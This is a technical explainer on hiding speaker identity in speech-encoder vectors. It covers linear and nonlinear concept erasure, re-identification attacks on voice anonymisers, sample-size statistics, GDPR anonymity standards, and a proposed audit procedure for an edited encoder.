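Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, but almost none of that information is usable without the key. Decrypting it makes the information usable without adding any. Similarly, processing a vector can increase its usable information about the speaker, but never its mutual information with the speaker. That explains how one more layer of a speech recogniser could make gender readable again after LEACE had hidden it from linear probes.

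In the VoxGuard study, Tsaprazlis and colleagues tried to tell whether two anonymised recordings came from speakers with the same accent or gender. Comparing embeddings by cosine similarity gave nearly random answers, but logistic regression trained on pairs of embeddings was almost always right.

### A speaker that linear probes miss

Suppose an encoder's vectors contain two numbers, each either 1 or −1. Ana's two numbers always match and Ben's always differ, a pattern called exclusive-or. Each speaker produces their two possible vectors equally often.

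| Speaker | Vector | Trained linear probe's probability for Ana | x₁ + x₂ | Size of x₁ + x₂, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 1) | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Ana | (−1, −1) | 50% | −2 | 2 |
| Ben | (1, −1) | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | (−1, 1) | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Both speakers' vectors average (0, 0), so a linear probe can do no better than give each speaker a probability of 50% for every vector. The usable information for linear probes is therefore zero, and LEACE would return the vectors unchanged. But a network with two hidden units identifies the speaker every time. One unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) and the other max(0, −x₁ − x₂), and their sum is 2 for Ana and 0 for Ben. The mutual information between vector and speaker is one bit, the maximum for two speakers.

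Linear probes can fail even when a linear rule could partly identify the speaker. A rule that names Ana only when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 is linear, and it is right for three of the four vectors. Ordinary training doesn't find this rule because no linear score lowers the average penalty. He and colleagues likewise note that when two groups have equal averages, some linear scores may still rank their members better than chance.

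A nonlinear probe can fail in the same way. If the vector has 20 such numbers, whose product is 1 for Ana and −1 for Ben, any 19 of them carry no information about the speaker. A probe that leaves out one number therefore does no better than chance, while an attacker who knows the rule is always right. A probe can also fail if the original two numbers are in neighbouring slices of speech. Each slice is then independent of the speaker, so no probe that receives one slice at a time can beat chance, whatever its size.

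Real encoders are unlikely to store voices so neatly, but large nonlinear traces do survive linear edits. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues removed gender from word vectors with a linear method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022). A linear classifier then predicted gender correctly 54% of the time, and a network with one hidden layer did so 97% of the time.

### Erasing nonlinear traces

One remedy is to give a linear method extra features computed from the original numbers. In the exclusive-or example, an engineer could add the product x₁x₂ as a third number, which is 1 for Ana and −1 for Ben, and then delete it. A kernel lets the method use many such combinations at once. It measures the similarity of two vectors with a formula that equals the dot product of their much longer feature lists, so the engineer never has to write those lists out.

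Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender using several kernels, then tested whether attackers could still identify it. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, an attacker using the same kernel and settings identified gender correctly 59% of the time on average. An attacker using a polynomial kernel with different settings was correct 98% of the time. A network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used.

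Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that such erasers block only attackers that are linear in one kernel's features. Their method trains a network to minimise the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up how strongly smooth functions of the vector vary together with smooth functions of the label. For a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the label are independent. In tests on text, their method brought the best of several nonlinear probes close to chance, while the strongest earlier method in each comparison left it 8 to 14 points above chance.

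Density matching aims for the same independence by making the classes' whole distributions equal, where LEACE equalises only their averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a kernel k, it is

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

where a and a′ are independent draws from Ana's vectors, and b and b′ from Ben's. In the exclusive-or example, the plain dot product gives an MMD of zero. With the squared dot product, the first two averages are both 4 and the third is 0, so MMD² is 8 and the difference between the speakers becomes visible. With the Gaussian kernel that Saillenfest and Lemberger use, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

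They looked for a projection that minimises this discrepancy and tested it on BERT's vectors for short biographies. Keeping 50 of the 768 dimensions lowered a nonlinear probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 54.1%, where chance is 53.5%. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.0% to 54.1%. With 150 dimensions kept, accuracy was 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for profession.

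In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) prove a guarantee that also covers what the edit preserves. An encoder turns a vector X into an erased version Z, and a decoder must rebuild X from Z and the true label. If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and Z is independent of the label, then Z contains everything in X except the label. In the exclusive-or example, Z could be x₁ alone, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1 for either speaker. The decoder could then work out x₂ from x₁ and the speaker's identity.

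The proof assumes that the rest of the information is independent of the label. This is doubtful for voices, because people differ in wording, rhythm and accent as well as timbre. Simai and colleagues accept that if the label and the other information are entangled, it may be impossible to erase the label perfectly while preserving the rest perfectly. They also state that training on a finite sample may not meet the proof's conditions, and they support their results with independence tests and nonlinear probes on held-out data. An engineer who uses the method therefore still has to test it with attackers.

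The same gap between a sample and the population affects HSIC and MMD. Akbari and colleagues found that a skewed sample made it harder to erase an attribute without losing useful information, which they attribute to a biased estimate of HSIC.

None of these four studies tested voices, which would be harder. Density matching sums the discrepancy between every pair of classes, so fitting it to 1,172 speakers would involve 686,206 pairs. Even then, the sum would have no term for a speaker added later.

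### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| New probes on speakers outside the fitting data | Whether the edit works on strangers, against probes of that kind | That a larger probe or a longer recording would also fail |
| Verifiers retrained on edited speech | Whether an attacker with the software can link recordings | That a better-trained verifier would also fail |
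| Attacks by outsiders | Whether the developers overlooked something | That nobody will think of a better attack later |
| Brief further training | Whether apparently erased information is easy to recover | Much, if the retrained layers receive the original voice |
| Comparison with a model that never had the data | Whether traces of someone's training recordings remain | Whether the model can still recognise or imitate that person |
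| Formal bound | A limit on every attacker, if the assumptions hold | Anything about signals that bypass the randomised step |

Probes need to be tested on speakers who weren't used to fit the edit, because Naowarat et al. found far more leakage for those speakers than for the ones who were. Probes also need to be run within subgroups, because information can leak there even when the overall result looks like success. He et al. used LEACE to hide whether chest X-rays came from patients with a chest tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the edited vectors still revealed who had a tube, even though an attack on them did worse overall than guessing from the diagnosis alone. For speech, the equivalent is to run the probes separately within each phone and each sex.

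Tomashenko and colleagues point out that a stronger verifier can even change the ranking of anonymisers. Outsiders bring a variety of attacks that a developer's own team may lack. In the Attacker Challenge, they lowered every system's equal error rate (EER) by at least 7 points.

Further training is informative only if it retrains the layers after the edit. If the speaker then becomes identifiable, the edited vectors must have still contained the information, because later layers cannot create it. Retraining the layers before the edit proves little, because they receive the original voice and may learn to encode the speaker's identity in directions that the edit doesn't change.

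A retrained reference model is the right comparison for traces of training data, but it has no direct equivalent for an encoder, which receives the speaker's voice with every recording. A useful substitute is a reference that contains only the words. A synthesiser reads each transcript aloud in one fixed voice, and the attacker trains on the vectors computed from that audio. Anything the attacker learns about the original speaker must come from the wording. An encoder that transmits words cannot hide those clues, so the attacker's accuracy on this audio is a fairer baseline than 1/N. Matching the baseline doesn't prove that identity is gone, as the X-rays show, so the tester should also compare people reading the same sentence, where the wording can't identify the speaker.

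Attacks can also check the assumptions behind a formal bound. In DP-VOXLET's tests, for example, speakers were easier to link than its stated guarantee allowed.

### Ranking the true speaker

An attacker can find a leak that the chosen measure doesn't show. Chandra and colleagues tested the seven systems from the Attacker Challenge with 40 speakers and a verifier retrained on each system's output. They used similarity rank disclosure, a rank-based measure in bits developed by Bäckström and colleagues. Guessing would rank the true speaker first 2.5% of the time, and identifying one person among 40 takes 5.3 bits.

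| System | Equal error rate | True speaker ranked first | Average disclosure | Largest disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3% | 12.8% | 0.52 bits | 2.35 bits |
| B4 | 30.3% | 12.4% | 0.26 bits | 2.30 bits |
| T12-5 | 33.2% | 5.4% | 0.11 bits | 1.32 bits |
| B5 | 34.3% | 7.6% | 0.14 bits | 1.60 bits |
| T25-1 | 39.8% | 4.9% | 0.05 bits | 0.96 bits |
| T10-2 | 40.8% | 69.4% | 3.12 bits | 4.79 bits |
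| T8-5 | 40.9% | 4.6% | 0.03 bits | 0.88 bits |

T10-2 and T8-5 have almost the same equal error rate (EER), but the true speaker ranked first 15 times as often with T10-2. The other six systems fall in nearly the same order on both measures.

Chandra and colleagues suspect that T10-2's enrolment recordings were only resynthesised in the speaker's own voice, not anonymised. The standard test compares those recordings with anonymised ones, so the mismatch would raise the EER without protecting anyone. It might also explain why the verifier that relied on rhythm and accent did so well against T10-2, since a mismatch in timbre would affect it less.

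Chandra and colleagues had pooled the enrolment and test recordings to get 40 speakers, and this helped expose the problem, perhaps as much as the new measure did. If their suspicion is right, some of the matches behind the 69.4% were probably between two unprotected recordings, so the figure does not measure how well T10-2 disguises a voice when it works as intended.

They warn that this measure also overstates privacy when the attacker is weak. A verifier trained only on natural speech ranked T10-2's true speakers first 20.8% of the time. Bäckström and colleagues found that disclosure grows with the length of the test sample, so a test on short clips understates the risk to someone who talks for ten minutes.

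### The VoxGuard protocol

VoxGuard treats re-identification as a membership question, in which an attacker decides whether a recording came from the enrolled person or somebody else. Tsaprazlis and colleagues run a strict version, where the two candidates say the same text, and a relaxed version, where the text varies. They also run a parallel pair of tests for attributes. They vary the verifier (off the shelf or retrained on anonymised speech), the number of reference recordings and the way of combining them, and report how many true matches the attacker finds at very low false-positive rates.

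They tested B5 with 100,000 comparisons per setting. The retrained verifier learned from one speech collection and attacked people from another. These are the results when the text varied:

| Verifier | Reference recordings | Scoring | Equal error rate | Matches found at 0.1% false positives | Matches found at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1 | – | 43.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
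| Retrained | 200 | Average | 36.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained | 200 | Best match | 20.8% | 58.7% | 52.8% |
| Off the shelf | 200 | Best match | 48.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

An auditor who tried only one of the other three attacks would have missed most of this leak. The attack that found it needs many recordings of the target, but an employer with archived meetings or a podcaster's fan could easily have 200.

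The protocol also converts each result into an estimated privacy budget. Under differential privacy with budget ε, an attack's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. An attack with a true-positive rate of 52.8% and a false-positive rate of 0.01% therefore rules out any budget below ln(0.528/0.0001), or about 8.6. Tsaprazlis and colleagues resample the comparisons and get 8.4. The estimate, which they call a worst-case loss, covers only the attacks they ran, and a better attack would raise it.

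Half of the 100,000 comparisons were between different people, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% means only five errors. The 0.1% column, with 50 errors, is more reliable. Tsaprazlis and colleagues do not say whether they kept recordings from the same session apart. If they did not, the best-match attack may have matched some recordings partly by room or microphone. The same-text test used synthetic voices modelled on only six speakers, so it provides little evidence of how exposure varies between people.

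### How many people to test

Suppose an attacker makes 300 independent attempts and identifies nobody. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that this attacker, though not necessarily any other, succeeds less than about 1% of the time on people and recordings like those tested. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

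The attempts must also be independent. Three hundred recordings of ten people are not 300 independent attempts, because some people are much easier to identify than others. If one person in 20 were fully exposed, a test with ten people would include no exposed person 60% of the time. To show that fewer than 1% of people are exposed, a tester needs 300 people. The VoicePrivacy Challenge's English test has 29 enrolled speakers, so even if an attack exposed none of them, as many as 10% of all speakers could still be exposed.

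### When is speech legally anonymous?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data. Under Recital 26, data is anonymous if nobody could identify the person using "all the means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and available technology. The law therefore doesn't require zero mutual information. An attack that needs a decade of computing might not count as reasonably likely, but one that uses free software and a rented computer probably would.

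The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident (EDPB, 2024). Regulators must decide case by case. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *AI development meets GDPR*, they should consider whether anyone could single out a person, link records about them or infer information about them. Some models can never qualify, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, an example from the opinion cited in Privacy-Web's *Hoe verhoudt de AVG zich tot AI-toepassingen*.

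The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July 2026, state that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) traces this relative approach to the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The final guidelines will replace guidance from 2014. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) reports that the draft also adds an element on re-identification by inference. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

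If a linear probe can identify speakers from an edited encoder's features no better than chance, that would be weak evidence under this test, since anyone can train a small nonlinear network. A speaker verifier retrained on the edited features is a more realistic standard, at least when the encoder and the edit are public. The strongest case would combine failed attacks by well-equipped outsiders with a formal bound. A regulator would still have to decide whether a limit of, say, 1% is low enough, because "insignificant" doesn't specify a threshold.

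Under the relative approach, whether the vectors are personal data also depends on who receives them. If a phone sends edited vectors to a server along with the user's account name, the vectors are personal data for the company that runs the server, however well the edit hides the voice. The same vectors might be anonymous for a researcher who receives them without the names, as long as the words don't identify anyone. The opinion's question about training data is separate, because an encoder could produce anonymous vectors while someone could still learn from its weights whose recordings trained it.

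### An audit for an edited encoder

Suppose a company wants phones to send edited vectors to a transcription server without revealing who is speaking. An audit could follow these steps in order. The thresholds are examples, and the company should set its own before testing begins.

1. Write down the claim: which vectors leave the phone, how much speech one person sends, what else the server receives, and what attackers may know. Then freeze the edit. The company passes if an outsider could run the audit from this document alone. If it also publishes the encoder, the claim can cover only the vectors, because anyone could run the encoder without the edit.

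2. Divide the speakers. Use at least 1,000 people to fit the edit, another 1,000 to train verifiers, and 300 more for testing. Record each test speaker in two sessions with different microphones, including some sentences that everyone reads. The condition is that nobody appears in more than one group.

3. Check the words. The word error rate should rise by no more than a tenth in relative terms. Without this condition, an edit that sets every vector to zero would pass the whole audit.

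4. Check the attackers. Run each one on unedited recordings, then on edited vectors with a faint artificial trace of each speaker added. At least one trace should follow the exclusive-or pattern and span two slices. An attacker qualifies if it identifies 95% of speakers before the edit, and every planted trace should be found by at least one attacker. If a trace goes unnoticed, the auditors need better attackers before they can conclude anything about the edit.

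5. Train new probes, linear and nonlinear, on each test speaker's first session and try them on the second. Give them single slices, averages and whole sequences, and repeat the test within each phone and each sex. The edit passes if no probe beats the words-only reference by more than one percentage point, and none beats chance by more than that on the shared sentences.

6. Retrain several verifiers on edited speech from the second group, including a large pretrained one and one that relies on rhythm. Vary the number of reference recordings, and try both average and best-match scoring. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no verifier should find more than 1% of true matches, and no test speaker should rank first in most of their searches.

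7. Continue training the layers that come after the edit, this time to identify speakers. The limits from step 6 apply again.

8. Invite outsiders. Publish the software and the edited training vectors, keep the test speakers' identities secret, and offer a prize for three months. The edit passes if no entry exceeds the limits from step 6.

9. Publish the result of the strongest attack, including the most exposed speaker and the number of people tested. If no attacker singled out any of the 300, the company can claim with 95% confidence that each attacker, taken alone, would single out fewer than 1% of similar speakers. The claim lapses when a clearly stronger verifier becomes public, and the company then has to repeat the audit from step 4.
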